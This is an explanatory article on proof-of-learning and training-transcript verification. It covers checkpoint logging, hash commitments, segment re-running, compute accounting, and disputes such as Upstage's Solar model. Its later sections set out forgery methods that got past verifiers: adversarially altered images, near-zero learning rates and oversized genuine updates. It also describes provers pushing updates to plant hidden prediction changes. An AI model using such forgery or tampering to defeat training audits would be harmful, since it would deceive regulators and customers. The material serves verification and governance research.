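# Proof-of-learning and training-transcript verification: checking claims about how a model was trained

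## What a developer can claim about training, and what a record of it contains

Training-transcript verification means checking a developer's claims about how it trained an AI model. The developer, or *prover*, claims to have trained a model on certain data with a certain amount of computation. An outsider, the *verifier*, wants evidence beyond the developer's word. In most schemes, the prover keeps a detailed record of the training and the verifier tests parts of it. The best-known early scheme is proof-of-learning, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues published in 2021 to let a developer show that it had done the work of training a model. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed using similar records to enforce rules on the training of large models, both within a country and between rival countries.

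### A training run

A neural network is a large mathematical function whose behavior depends on adjustable numbers, its weights. Large models have hundreds of billions of them. A training run sets their values, usually starting from random ones. Software draws these initial weights from a pseudorandom generator, a procedure whose output is determined entirely by one short number, the seed. Anyone who has the seed and the code can reproduce the initial weights.

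The software then takes a small portion of the training data, a batch, and runs the network on it. For a language model the batch is text, and the task is to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one). A loss function scores how far off the predictions were. From that score the software computes the gradient, which gives for every weight the direction and rate at which changing it would raise the loss, and it moves all the weights a little the other way:

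new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

Most large runs use a more elaborate rule, such as the Adam optimizer, which also keeps running averages of past gradients. The software repeats this process with the next batch, for many thousands of updates. It periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the current weights, mainly so that a hardware failure does not destroy weeks of work. The developer chooses the learning rate, batch size and other settings (the hyperparameters), and additional seeds fix the order of the data and other random choices.

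For today's language models, this is only the first stage, pretraining. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model attempts tasks, and the software adjusts the weights to favor attempts that scored well. Much of the training data therefore comes from the run itself, which makes it harder to fix the data in advance.

Developers measure the size of a run in arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb for pretraining is six operations per weight per token. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had 175 billion weights and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the rule gives 3.15 × 10^23 operations. Shavit lists 3.14 × 10^23.

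### Hashes and commitments

A record of all this is of little use if the developer can rewrite it later. Cryptographic hash functions can help with this problem. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The common SHA-256 function produces 256 bits whether the input is a sentence or an entire training set. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one letter of the file gives an unrelated hash. If the function is secure, it is also infeasible to find two files with the same hash or to recover a file from its hash.

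To make a commitment, the developer hashes the data together with a random string and publishes only the hash. Later it gives the data and the string to the verifier, who recomputes the hash and compares it with the published one. The developer cannot substitute other data, because it could not find any that produces the same hash. Outsiders learn nothing about the contents before the handover. The random string prevents guessing. Without it, someone who suspected that the committed file was a particular book could hash the book and look for a match.

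A commitment shows that a file existed by a certain date and has not changed since, but not that the developer trained on it. Hashes also don't show how close two sets of weights are. If a repeated computation gives weights that differ only in the last digit of one number, the two hashes will look unrelated, so a verifier who repeats part of a run has to measure the distance between the weights themselves.

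### The training transcript

Shavit defines the training transcript as a set of three things, T = {M, D, W}:

- M is the metadata that someone would need to reproduce the run, including the hyperparameters, the random seed and the loss function.
- D is the training data, as an ordered sequence of batches.
- W is a collection of checkpoints from along the way. If the run used an optimizer like Adam, each checkpoint should include the optimizer's running averages as well.

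In practice the record has to include the training code too. With this record, a verifier can check any segment, meaning the training between two consecutive checkpoints. The verifier loads the earlier checkpoint, trains on the listed batches and checks whether the result is close to the later checkpoint. Storing the record costs money because each checkpoint of a large model may take up terabytes.

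The finished weights cannot replace the training record, because there is no general way to work backward from them to the history that produced them. Each update makes a small change to the weights, and only the sum of these changes remains at the end. The weights are still a good test of a proposed history, because training with the same settings and the same data in the same order gives nearly the same weights. Shavit points out that even the portion of a model held on a single chip has far more than 2^1,000,000 possible values, so nobody will arrive at the right ones by chance. But a dishonest prover can propose a false history. In Shavit's simplest example, the prover claims that the weights are the random starting values and that no training has happened yet. A prover could also report one long run as several short ones, each "initialized" where the last one stopped.

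The verifier also cannot simply repeat the whole run. That would take as much compute as the original, and the prover would have to hand over data and weights it wants to keep secret. Even then, small hardware differences would make the repeat drift from the original. Shavit adds the worse possibility that a prover might construct a second, different transcript that leads to the same weights.

### Four claims

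People often run together four claims about a model:

1. This much computation went into it.
2. The developer trained it on this data.
3. The developer did no other training.
4. The training served this purpose.

From a genuine transcript, a verifier can calculate the amount of computation used in training, which depends on the size of the network and the number and size of the batches. A verifier who has established that the listed batches produced the weights can also search those batches for particular kinds of data. One of Shavit's examples is checking whether a language model's training text contained code for breaking into computers.

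A transcript cannot show that the developer did no other training, because that training would be missing from it. Shavit suggests that responsible companies start publishing hashed transcripts of their large runs, but concedes that this would not prove they had trained nothing else. To establish that, a verifier has to know what all the developer's chips were doing, which is why Shavit's scheme includes inspecting a random sample of them. For the same reason, a transcript that passes checking can show that a developer used *at least* a certain number of operations on a model, but to show that it used *at most* that number, the verifier must also rule out work that the developer omitted.

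A verifier can use a transcript to test what computation a developer ran, but it has to infer the developer's purpose. If two developers run the same code on the same data and end with the same weights, their transcripts are identical, even if one wants to find and repair security holes and the other wants to exploit them. Shavit makes a weaker version of this point, that training for social benefit and training for criminal misuse need the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. Where the code or data do differ, a transcript is some evidence of purpose. For example, a developer who claimed to be training a weather model would need to explain a large store of exploit code in the training data. Shavit therefore frames enforceable rules in terms of things a verifier can measure. One example limits how well a model may score on certain benchmarks if its developer has used more than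 a set amount of reinforcement learning for writing code.

### A claim that outsiders cannot check

On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made a claim of this sort in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan attributed the efficiency to rapid progress in algorithms. At the speed Shavit assumes for an NVIDIA H100 chip, 10^26 operations would occupy about 3,200 such chips for a year, and more in practice, because chips never run at full speed throughout.

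The estimates that Kaplan was correcting rest on loose, indirect evidence, as a discussion on the forum LessWrong the next day shows. Commenting under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov recalled having guessed 3 × 10^26 operations for the Claude Opus 4 models, or about 50,000 H100s' worth of computing, based partly on Anthropic's prices and the cost of running the hardware. After Kaplan's post, Nesov cut the estimate to about 25,000 H100s by assuming a different number format, less efficient use of the chips and half as many training tokens per weight. This implied a model with about 450 billion active weights (those it uses for any one token) instead of 650 billion. All of these are guesses. If the public evidence is consistent with both estimates, it can do little to confirm or refute Kaplan's.

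Financial figures do not narrow it down much either. Josh You of the research group Epoch AI, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, but that figure covers the whole company rather than any one training run.

A transcript would help only to a limited extent, because "fewer than 10^26" is a ceiling, and a verifier would have to make sure that no training was missing from the record. The verifier would first need to know what the count includes. backslashN relays a clarification on Twitter that it covers the training after pretraining. Nesov also speculates that one of the Opus models may owe something to distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually larger, one. Whether some of the larger model's computation should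 then count toward the smaller model's total depends on the definition used. The word "most" also allows for exceptions, and Nesov notes that Anthropic's largest models may have used more.

None of this is a reason to think the figure is false, but its accuracy matters because many proposals for international agreements on AI rely on monitoring large concentrations of chips. backslashN argues that if developers can build frontier models with less computation than people had assumed, smaller, unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner. Anthropic acknowledges in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that "the world can’t see what’s going on inside AI labs", and it plans to bring in independent evaluators with access to its internal systems and data.

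### A dispute over a model's origin

The South Korean company Upstage recently opened its records for Solar Open 100B, a language model with about 100 billion weights that it built for a government program to create domestic models. The science ministry required entrants to train from scratch and judged this by evidence such as random initial weights and a fully traceable training process, KoreaTechDesk reported. On January 1, 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of the rival company Sionic AI, publicly accused Upstage of deriving the model from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Ko's evidence was a 96.8% similarity between certain weights in the two models, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*.

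Upstage answered the next day. Its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, showed training logs and checkpoints to about 70 people from industry and government, while some 2,000 more watched online, Digital Today reported. The logs included loss curves that started high and fell gradually, as expected of a network that begins with random weights. A copy of a finished model would start with a low loss. On January 3 Ko apologized for going public before checking further.

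The statistic behind the accusation turned out to be worthless. It was the cosine similarity of the two models' LayerNorm weights, which rescale the signals passing through each layer of a network. Cosine similarity measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and because LayerNorm weights are nearly all positive and close together, almost any two models will score high. *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, by Ko's company, Sionic AI, subtracted the average from each list first, and the similarity between Solar and GLM fell to about 0.01. An unrelated Microsoft model scored about 0.02 against each of them. INTELLECT-3, whose developer is known to have started from GLM-4.5-Air, scored about 1.0 against it. Comparing a model's weights with those of a suspected parent can therefore reveal that it was derived from that parent, but Sionic AI concluded that LayerNorm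 weights could not establish whether Solar was derived from GLM.

Some of Upstage's own statistics were no better. Kim said that the disputed weights made up only about 0.0004% of the model and that the other 99.9996% was therefore completely different. The first figure is about right, since two lists of 4,096 numbers in each of 47 layers come to about 385,000 weights out of 100 billion. But it is only the size of the part Ko had examined, and doesn't show whether the rest was different. KoreaTechDesk wrongly reported it as the share of weights that matched.

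The logs and checkpoints were better evidence, but they fell short of verification in the sense used here. Upstage had produced the files itself and chose what to show. The press reports describe a presentation and a discussion. They don't mention an outsider re-running a segment of the training, or any commitments that Upstage had published before the accusation. A plausible loss curve is easy to fake, and a sequence of checkpoints that follow from one another is much harder, but only if someone re-runs the training between them. KoreaTechDesk reported that the government planned a further check of its own.

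### Who might verify

How much checking is enough depends on who is asking and on what the prover would gain by cheating. A buyer who pays a cloud company to train a model wants to know that the company did the work, kept the buyer's data private and let nobody plant a backdoor (a hidden behavior that a secret signal sets off). A company that cheats to save money will not forge a record if forgery costs more than honest training, so the buyer only needs forgery to be that expensive. In a court case over who owns a model, the likely cheat is someone who has copied the finished weights but lacks a record of the training that produced them. Jia and colleagues designed proof-of-learning for this situation.

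A regulator has a harder problem, because the suspect did the training and knows the true transcript. Shavit warns that such a developer may be willing to spend double, once on the forbidden run and again on making it look permitted. But a regulator can require companies to keep records and punish those that refuse. It also has to keep the burden tolerable, and Shavit thinks developers would accept a 1% increase in computing costs far more readily than a 20% increase.

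A rival state has the same problem but cannot compel anyone. It may face government hackers who tamper with chips, and it cannot expect the other side to hand over its best model for inspection. For such cases, Shavit proposes running the verification on a cluster that is cut off from outside networks and whose chips both sides trust. The prover would bring the data and checkpoints there and show that they match the hashes it reported earlier. The verifier would learn the test results without seeing the data.

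## The first proof-of-learning protocol: log checkpoints and re-run some of them

Someone who steals a finished model gets its final weights but not the thousands of earlier versions from training. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) presents a protocol that uses this difference. The prover saves checkpoints during training. The verifier later re-runs the training between some of them and checks that the resulting weights roughly match the saved ones.

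Several later schemes build on this one. Shavit drew heavily on it for the transcript checks described above. *SEDULity* (2025) adapts proof-of-learning to blockchains, whose participants have no reason to trust one another, and *OVIG* (2026) applies similar checks to outside companies that train models for customers. For treaties between states, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes re-running part of a declared training run in a data center that both sides trust.

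### What the proof is meant to show

Jia and colleagues had two uses in mind. One is settling who owns a model after a leak or theft, with the developer as the prover and a court or similar body as the verifier. In a blog post about the protocol, *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) compare a model to a car. A buyer owns a car because they spent money on it, and a model's owner has likewise put computation into the model. A court would presumably need to know more, such as whether the person who ran the training was working for somebody else, but evidence of who did the work would help.

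The other use is distributed training, in which a model's owner spreads the work over many machines that belong to other people. Each machine receives some batches, performs some updates and sends back the resulting weights. A faulty machine or a malicious operator can send back wrong weights and spoil the whole run. The machine's operator is the prover, and the model's owner is the verifier, who can repeat a sample of the updates to check whether the machine performed them.

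The protocol assumes that the attacker has the final weights, the architecture, the settings and the entire training set, and may alter the data. The attacker lacks the randomness of the original run: the initial weights, the order of the batches, the seeds and the small errors from the hardware. These assumptions fit a thief well, but not a developer under investigation by a regulator.

Jia and colleagues state their security goal in terms of cost, counting both computation and storage:

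expected cost of verifying ≤ expected cost of training ≤ expected cost of spoofing

Anyone can produce a valid proof by training the model again from scratch. The protocol isn't designed to prevent this, because a thief who retrains the model has saved no work by stealing it. A spoof counts as successful only if it takes less work than training. The protocol was also meant to accept honest proofs even when the verifier uses different hardware, and to let developers make proofs without changing how they train.

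### Creating a proof

Suppose that training makes E passes over the data, called epochs, and that each epoch consists of S updates. The whole run then has E × S updates. The prover chooses a checkpointing interval, k, and proceeds as follows:

1. It draws the initial weights from a standard random distribution and records which one. If it starts from an existing model instead, it attaches a proof for that model.
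2. At every update, it records which training examples were in the batch (their indices in the dataset), a signature of those examples (in practice a hash), and settings such as the learning rate.
3. Every k updates, it saves the weights.
4. At the end, it encrypts the whole record with the verifier's public key, signs the result with its own private key and publishes it with a timestamp.

The encryption keeps a thief from reading and copying the record. If a thief republishes the encrypted file as their own, the timestamp shows who published first. The hashes of the data keep a cheat from publishing a made-up series of checkpoints and only afterwards looking for data that would make it pass verification.

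If the training data is private, the prover can publish only the hashes and hold back the examples until the verifier asks for them. The authors call this lazy verification. It provides limited privacy because the verifier still has to see the data for every segment it re-runs.

The code released with *Proof-of-Learning* implements the logging and the checks, but not the encryption, signing or timestamping. It hashes the whole dataset once instead of hashing each batch.

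### Checking a proof

The verifier checks the signature, decrypts the record and tests whether the initial weights look random. Within each epoch, it then measures the distance between each checkpoint and the next, and re-runs the Q segments with the largest distances. For each one, it compares the data with the published hashes, loads the earlier checkpoint, performs the k recorded updates and measures the distance between the result and the later checkpoint, called the reproduction error. The verifier rejects the proof if this error exceeds a threshold, δ, for any re-run segment.

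The verifier checks the initial weights with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures how well a set of numbers fits a given distribution. It tests each layer separately, and the proof fails if any layer has a p-value below 0.01. This stops a thief from presenting the stolen weights as the starting point. Jia and colleagues tried the test on two image classifiers. On average, it detected training after seven updates in one and after a single update in the other, when both were still barely better than guessing.

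The test is a little too sensitive because it doesn't account for the number of layers. If each layer of a 20-layer network has a 1% chance of failing by bad luck, an honest prover will fail about 18% of the time. The prover can easily avoid this by running the test before training and drawing new weights if the first ones fail.

Checking the largest changes defends against one particular forgery. A thief briefly trains a fresh network to get a genuine record that starts from random weights. The thief also trains the stolen model for one more epoch, which changes its weights slightly and produces a second genuine record. When the thief joins the two records, every segment is genuine except the one that jumps from the fresh network's weights to the stolen model's.

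In the paper's tests, this jump was about as large as the distance between two unrelated models and much larger than any honest update, so re-running the largest update of every epoch was enough to find it. A verifier who picked the same number of updates at random would have had a 1 in 390 chance of finding it.

But Jia and colleagues pointed out that a forger who knew Q could exploit this rule by using a very large learning rate to make Q genuine but oversized updates in every epoch, so that the verifier would check only those. They suggested raising Q, adding some random checks, or watching for the drop in performance that oversized updates would probably cause. Later schemes have moved toward choosing segments at random. In SEDULity, each verifier picks random stages of the training to repeat. *SciCheck* (2026) makes the prover commit to its checkpoints first, then selects segments using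 a number generated afterwards, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain. The prover can't know in advance which segments will be checked, but a random sample may well miss a single bad one.

### How close is close enough

A verifier can't demand an exact match, because hardware adds small, unpredictable errors to each update. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) tested how much these errors matter on two standard image classifiers, ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 and the larger ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100. Each dataset has 50,000 small training images. Training took 200 epochs of 390 updates each.

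The authors divided every reproduction error by a reference distance, which is how far apart two models end up if they share an architecture and a dataset but start from different random weights and see the batches in a different order. A value near 1 means that the repeated run has ended up about as far from the original as an unrelated model would. These are the largest errors they found, measured by ordinary (Euclidean) distance:

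| What was repeated | ResNet-20 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Single updates | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| The whole run | 0.955 | 0.815 |
| The whole run, with deterministic operations | 0.569 | 0.816 |

Repeating a whole run is thus nearly useless as a check, even with the same initial weights and the same sequence of batches. Errors accumulate over 78,000 updates until the two runs have little in common. Deterministic operations, a setting that makes the software avoid some sources of randomness, helped with one model but not the other. They also slowed training and reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point. Re-running short segments works much better, because the verifier starts each one from the prover's own checkpoint and the errors have little time to grow.

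The threshold has to be larger than the largest honest error and well below the reference distance. Since the error grows with the length of a segment, a prover who saves checkpoints less often needs a larger threshold. Jia and colleagues write in the blog post that they set it about two orders of magnitude below the reference distance, but the default in their released code is looser. For Euclidean distance, one of the four measures the code uses, the threshold is 10, while the reference distances were 71.4 for ResNet-20 and 58.2 for ResNet-50. The default is therefore 14% and 17% of the reference distance instead of about 1%. A looser threshold lets a forger get away with larger errors.

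### What it costs

The prover has to store E × S / k checkpoints, so the storage needed is

(E × S / k) × size of the weights

and the verifier has to repeat E × Q × k updates, which is a fraction Q × k / S of the original training. The table applies these formulas to the run of 200 epochs with 390 updates each, or 78,000 in total, for a verifier who checks one segment per epoch (Q = 1). The last column shows how much storage the same number of checkpoints would take for a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes per weight.

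| Interval k | Checkpoints | Updates repeated | Share of training | Storage for a trillion weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 390 | 200 | 78,000 | 100% | 0.4 petabytes |
| 100 | 780 | 20,000 | 26% | 1.6 petabytes |
| 12 | 6,500 | 2,400 | 3% | 13 petabytes |
| 1 | 78,000 | 200 | 0.3% | 156 petabytes |

Saving one checkpoint per epoch, as in the first row, makes verification take as much computation as training. Each epoch is then a single segment, so a verifier who re-runs the largest segment of every epoch repeats the entire run. This only just meets the requirement that verification take no more computation than training. Jia and colleagues correctly emphasize that this setting needs no extra storage for developers who already save a checkpoint every epoch, as many do, and that the reproduction error stays well below 1.

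Saving checkpoints more often reduces the verifier's computation but increases the prover's storage. With Q fixed, the number of checkpoints multiplied by the number of repeated updates is the same in every row, so halving one doubles the other. The released code defaults to k = 100 and Q = 2, so the verifier would repeat 40,000 updates for this run, or about half the training. The verification formula doesn't count the work of reading checkpoints. The verifier has to read all of them to find the largest changes, including those it will never train from.

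None of this was a serious burden for the image classifiers. For a model with a trillion weights, the formula gives 2 terabytes per checkpoint, which is too low because it leaves out the optimizer's internal state, which the released code saves. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight. If the prover stores these and the weights at four bytes each, a checkpoint takes 12 terabytes, and 780 of them take more than 9 petabytes.

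Large language models raise another difficulty because they typically see most of their training data only once, which makes the run a single long epoch. A verifier who followed the rule literally with k = 100 and Q = 1 would re-run just 100 of 78,000 updates, which would take very little compute but leave nearly the whole record untested. To repeat a quarter of the run, as in the second row of the table, the verifier would have to set Q at about 200. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists proof-of-learning among its unsolved problems.

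The verifier needs the actual weights, both to start a segment and to measure the reproduction error at its end, so the prover can't save space by storing only hashes. In *SciCheck*, the prover combines the hashes of each epoch's checkpoints into one short hash and publishes it at the end of the epoch. The random draw then decides which segments the verifier will check, and the prover saves space by deleting the others. It never has to hold more than one epoch's checkpoints plus the segments drawn so far.

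There is a cost in privacy as well. If the prover shuffles the data anew for each epoch, the share of the dataset that the verifier can expect to see is

1 − (1 − Q × k / S)^E

With k = 1 and Q = 1, the verifier in the example repeats only 200 updates but still sees about 40% of the training set. With k = 100, it sees nearly the whole set. The paper suggests that the prover and verifier could use multi-party computation, a family of cryptographic methods for computing on data without revealing it, but verification would then require more computation.

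### Models that start from earlier weights

Many developers begin with an existing model and train it further, so their initial weights fail the test for randomness. The test is needed because a thief could otherwise train a stolen model for a few more steps, hand over a genuine record of those steps and claim that random initialization happened to produce good starting weights.

Jia and colleagues therefore require a chain of trust. If a model's training started from earlier weights, its proof must come with a previously published proof for those weights. That proof may depend on an earlier one, and so on back to a model that started from random weights. The verifier keeps a list of the proofs it has already checked, so it doesn't have to check them again when someone else builds on the same model.

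Such a rule would have addressed the central question in the dispute over Solar Open 100B, which was whether Upstage had started from Zhipu AI's weights. If it had, its first checkpoint would have failed the test for randomness, and Upstage would have needed a proof for Zhipu AI's model.

The chain works only if whoever trained the earlier model made and published a proof. An honest chain's chance of passing is the product of the chances for each of its proofs, so if each has a 95% chance, a chain of four will pass only about 81% of the time. The authors had no practical experience to judge how serious this would be. The chain also covers only models that start from another model's weights. Someone who queries a model and trains a new one to imitate its answers can make a valid proof for the imitation, and nothing in that proof will point to the original.

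### Why running training backwards doesn't pay

A thief who has the final weights might try to work backwards from them to a training history. Jia and colleagues first show that nobody can expect to recover the original history this way. Each update adds a little random error, so the uncertainty about the path (its entropy) grows in proportion to the number of updates, and the number of possible paths grows exponentially.

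The thief doesn't need the original history, however. Any history that passes the checks will do. To undo one update, the thief has to find old weights that satisfy

old weights − learning rate × gradient at the old weights = new weights

The thief knows the new weights, but the gradient depends on the old ones, which the thief is trying to find. No known formula solves this equation for neural networks, so the thief has to guess the old weights, compute the gradient there, check how far off the result is and improve the guess. Every guess requires at least one gradient, which takes about as much computation as one step of training. Undoing the whole run should therefore take at least as much computation as the run itself. In experiments with LeNet5, a small network that reads handwritten digits, undoing a step took roughly ten times as much computation as a training step.

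The thief could try to save effort by taking fewer, larger steps backwards. With LeNet5 this failed because the errors grew quickly after a few steps at learning rates above 0.0001. The authors also reversed 50 updates of each ResNet. The reproduction errors were 0.048 for ResNet-20 and 0.016 for ResNet-50, compared with 0.001 and 0.002 for honest single updates. A carefully chosen threshold would catch errors of this size, but the default Euclidean threshold in the released code would accept both. The reversed runs also failed because they did not end at weights that looked random. When the authors reversed all 50 updates of a model trained for exactly 50, at least one layer clearly failed the test for randomness.

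Jia and colleagues conjectured, but could not prove, that reversing training with one family of numerical methods always takes at least as much computation as training. Even if the conjecture is true, it covers only forgers who run the training backwards. The verifier will accept any series of checkpoints that begins with random-looking weights and whose re-run segments land within the threshold, however the prover produced it. Other researchers soon found ways to construct such a series with less computation, and in August 2025 Chang, Jiang and colleagues wrote in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* that nobody had yet fixed the weakness.

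## How false proofs passed the checks, and which checks were repaired

The first successful forgery of a proof-of-learning appeared in 2021, the same year as the protocol. Researchers have since traced such forgeries to the verifier's use of a fixed threshold for the reproduction error and its practice of re-running only the segments with the largest changes. Both have repairs, but nobody has settled whether a thief with the final weights could produce an entirely valid training history for less than the cost of training.

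### A threshold that ignores how far the weights moved

The verifier compares the reproduction error with the threshold δ and ignores how far the weights moved during the segment. Suppose δ is 10, the default in the released code, and two logged checkpoints are only 1 apart. If re-running the segment doesn't move the weights at all, the error is 1, and the verifier accepts the segment. A forger can therefore pass the check by placing closely spaced checkpoints between random weights and the stolen model, as long as re-running each segment moves the weights very little.

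Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) did this in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* by altering the training images, which the original threat model allowed. An adversarial example is an image with changes too small to see that make a network misclassify it. The researchers made similarly faint changes, but chose them so that the network already fitted the images almost perfectly and had almost nothing left to learn from them. In their CIFAR-10 example, the squared length of the gradient fell from about 61 to 0.12.

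Altering images takes computation too. By their count, each step of the forged record needs one ordinary gradient computation and ten rounds of alteration at three gradient computations each, or 31 in total. Honest training took 78,000 steps at one gradient computation each. Forging is therefore cheaper if the forged record has fewer than

78,000 / 31 ≈ 2,516 steps

The record can't be too short either, or the gaps between its checkpoints will exceed the threshold. In timed tests on CIFAR-10, forgeries with between about 1,000 and 4,000 steps passed and took less time than training. On CIFAR-100, the range was 1,300 to 1,700 steps. The method also worked with images the owner had never trained on, so a verifier could not expose it by looking for altered copies of the owner's data.

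Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), a group that included everyone who wrote the original paper, replied in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*. They agreed that the protocol was insecure, but objected that this forgery needed a lax verifier. For CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues had used segments of 100 updates and a threshold of 10% of the reference distance. When Fang and colleagues made both ten times smaller, the forgery stopped working.

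They were right that the verifier, not the forger, should choose these settings. But the settings were not unusual, since the released proof-of-learning code has the same segment length by default and an even looser threshold.

Fang and colleagues then found a forgery that works against any fixed threshold and takes almost no computation. The prover supplies the learning rate as part of the record. If the rate is close to zero, re-running a segment barely moves the weights, whatever the data, so the forger doesn't need to alter images. They estimate that each forged segment takes at most as much computation as running the network forward once. An honest segment of 100 updates takes about 300 times as much.

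In a test, the forgery passed even when the verifier re-ran every segment and set the threshold at 0.8% of the reference distance. Lowering the threshold further would not help, because the forger could space the checkpoints more closely, while honest proofs would begin to fail. Zhang and colleagues had suggested using a lower threshold late in training, when honest errors are smaller, but they saw that a forger could again space the checkpoints more closely.

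### Scaling the threshold to the update

The repair that Fang and colleagues propose is to compare the error with the size of the update. Let g be the change in the weights that the prover logged for a segment, and g′ the change that the verifier gets by re-running it. The verifier accepts only if

‖g − g′‖ < α × min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

where ‖ ‖ means length and α is a constant. In the example above, the logged change has length 1 and the re-run moves the weights by, say, 0.001. The error is still about 1, but the threshold is now 0.001 × α, so the segment fails. Spacing the checkpoints more closely doesn't help the forger any more, because the threshold shrinks with them.

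With α = 1, the rule also limits the direction of the update, since g and g′ must point within 60 degrees of each other. Neither can be twice as long as the other. In tests on both image classifiers, this threshold rejected the new forgery and that of Zhang and colleagues, the two working attacks known at the time. It also accepted five honest runs with a learning rate 100 times smaller than usual, so it doesn't reject updates just for being small.

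Sixty degrees is still a wide margin. Fang and colleagues proved that there is a smallest threshold for any required rate of accepting honest updates, but they could not say how to find it because the noise depends on the prover's hardware and software. They left open whether a forger could get past even the best threshold.

Later experiments show why the slack matters. In *SciCheck*, the verifier divides the error by the distance that the weights moved in the re-run, and calibrates the limit on a training run of its own. Segments that the prover never computed had an error of 1, which was above every limit, so they were rejected. But for one kind of network, whose computations didn't repeat exactly on a GPU, the limits ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. One segment passed although the prover had computed only 35 of its 50 updates, because its error was 0.58 and the limit in that test was 0.65. Verification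 also took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as training the model again, mostly because of the verifier's calibration run.

A prover who actually trains the model can also exploit a loose threshold. In *OVIG*, the attacker nudged each update toward changing one chosen prediction, as strongly as the verifier's check would allow. The table shows how many of these attempts succeeded when the check was a fixed limit on the distance between weights, calibrated on honest runs.

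| Updates per segment | BERT-large | Qwen3-4B | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0% | 60% |
| 10 | 4% | 5% | 100% |
| 100 | 5% | 13% | 100% |
| 400 | 11% | 31% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 11% | 100% | 100% |

Longer segments need a looser limit, which leaves more room for the attacker's push. The attacker chose the predictions that were easiest to change, so the percentages would be lower for an arbitrary target. Still, ordinary tests of the finished model would not have revealed the tampering. In a separate test of ten successful attacks on each of two models, overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points.

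*OVIG* replaces the single distance with a comparison of gradients. The verifier computes the gradient at the prover's checkpoint and at its own result, using the same batch, and checks the whole spread of differences between them against limits measured on honest runs across ten types of GPU. None of the attempts passed this check at any segment length. The tests on Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights, mostly trained a single layer of about 25 million. The protocol doesn't cover attacks on the optimizer's running averages.

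More radically, *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposes leaving almost no tolerance by prescribing the random seeds and requiring high numerical precision.

### Letting the prover influence what is checked

A better threshold does not help with segments that the verifier never re-runs. The original protocol's designers had warned that a forger who knew Q, the number of largest changes re-run in each epoch, might use up the verifier's checks on oversized but genuine updates. Fang and colleagues carried out this attack with Q = 5. The verifier always picked the five genuine updates and accepted the proof, although the rest of each epoch was invented. If every segment is a single update, such a forger performs 5 of every 390 updates, or about 1.3% of the training.

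Raising Q only increases the work of forgery in proportion. Fang and colleagues argue that the verifier needs a *representative* subset of updates, meaning one that is sure to include an invalid update if the record has any. Nobody knows how to select such a subset that is smaller than the whole record. They doubt that any rule applied to each update in isolation can do it, since the validity of one update implies nothing about the next.

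Choosing segments at random, after the prover has committed to the record, takes the choice away from the prover. The verifier gives up certainty and gets a probability that it can calculate. If a fraction f of the segments is false and the verifier re-runs m of them, the chance of finding at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − f)^m

If 5% of the segments are false and the verifier re-runs 60 chosen at random, the chance that at least one of them is false is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. If only one segment in 1,000 is false, the chance is 1 − 0.999^60, or about 6%. The table gives some other cases.

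| False segments | 10 re-run | 60 re-run | 300 re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 99.8% | nearly 100% |
| 5% | 40% | 95% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 45% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 6% | 26% |

The formula treats each draw as independent. A verifier who never picks the same segment twice does slightly better, but must still re-run 950 segments for a 95% chance of finding a single false one among 1,000.

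The formula does not depend on the length of the run. Sixty segments are 6% of a run with 1,000 segments and 0.06% of a run with 100,000, but checking them is equally good at exposing a record that is 5% false. A verifier who only wants to know that the prover did most of the training can therefore check a small fraction of a long run, chosen at random.

Measurements in *SciCheck* roughly agree with the formula. With ten segments re-run and 10% of the record fabricated, the formula predicts that 35% of forgeries will pass. In the measurements, between 31% and 49% passed, depending on the type of network. With 30% fabricated, 2% to 4% passed, and with half fabricated, none did. The highest pass rate, 22 out of 45, was almost entirely due to bad luck, because in 21 of those 22 passes none of the ten segments drawn was fabricated.

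The calculation holds only if the prover can't see any of the draws before committing to the whole run. But *SciCheck* saves storage by announcing the draws after each epoch, which breaks this condition. If the total number of draws is fixed, a prover who has seen them all knows that nobody will check the rest of the run. *SciCheck* suggests giving every segment the same independent chance of selection, so that past draws reveal nothing about later ones. The verifier also has to confirm that each segment ends where the next begins and that the last one ends at the submitted model. Otherwise the prover could commit to segments from one run and submit the model from another.

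Random sampling is worse than the old rule at catching one large jump, so a verifier can use both. A forger then can't simply reach the stolen weights through many small false steps, because the sample would probably include one. The forger can still reach them in a single jump if enough oversized genuine updates hide it.

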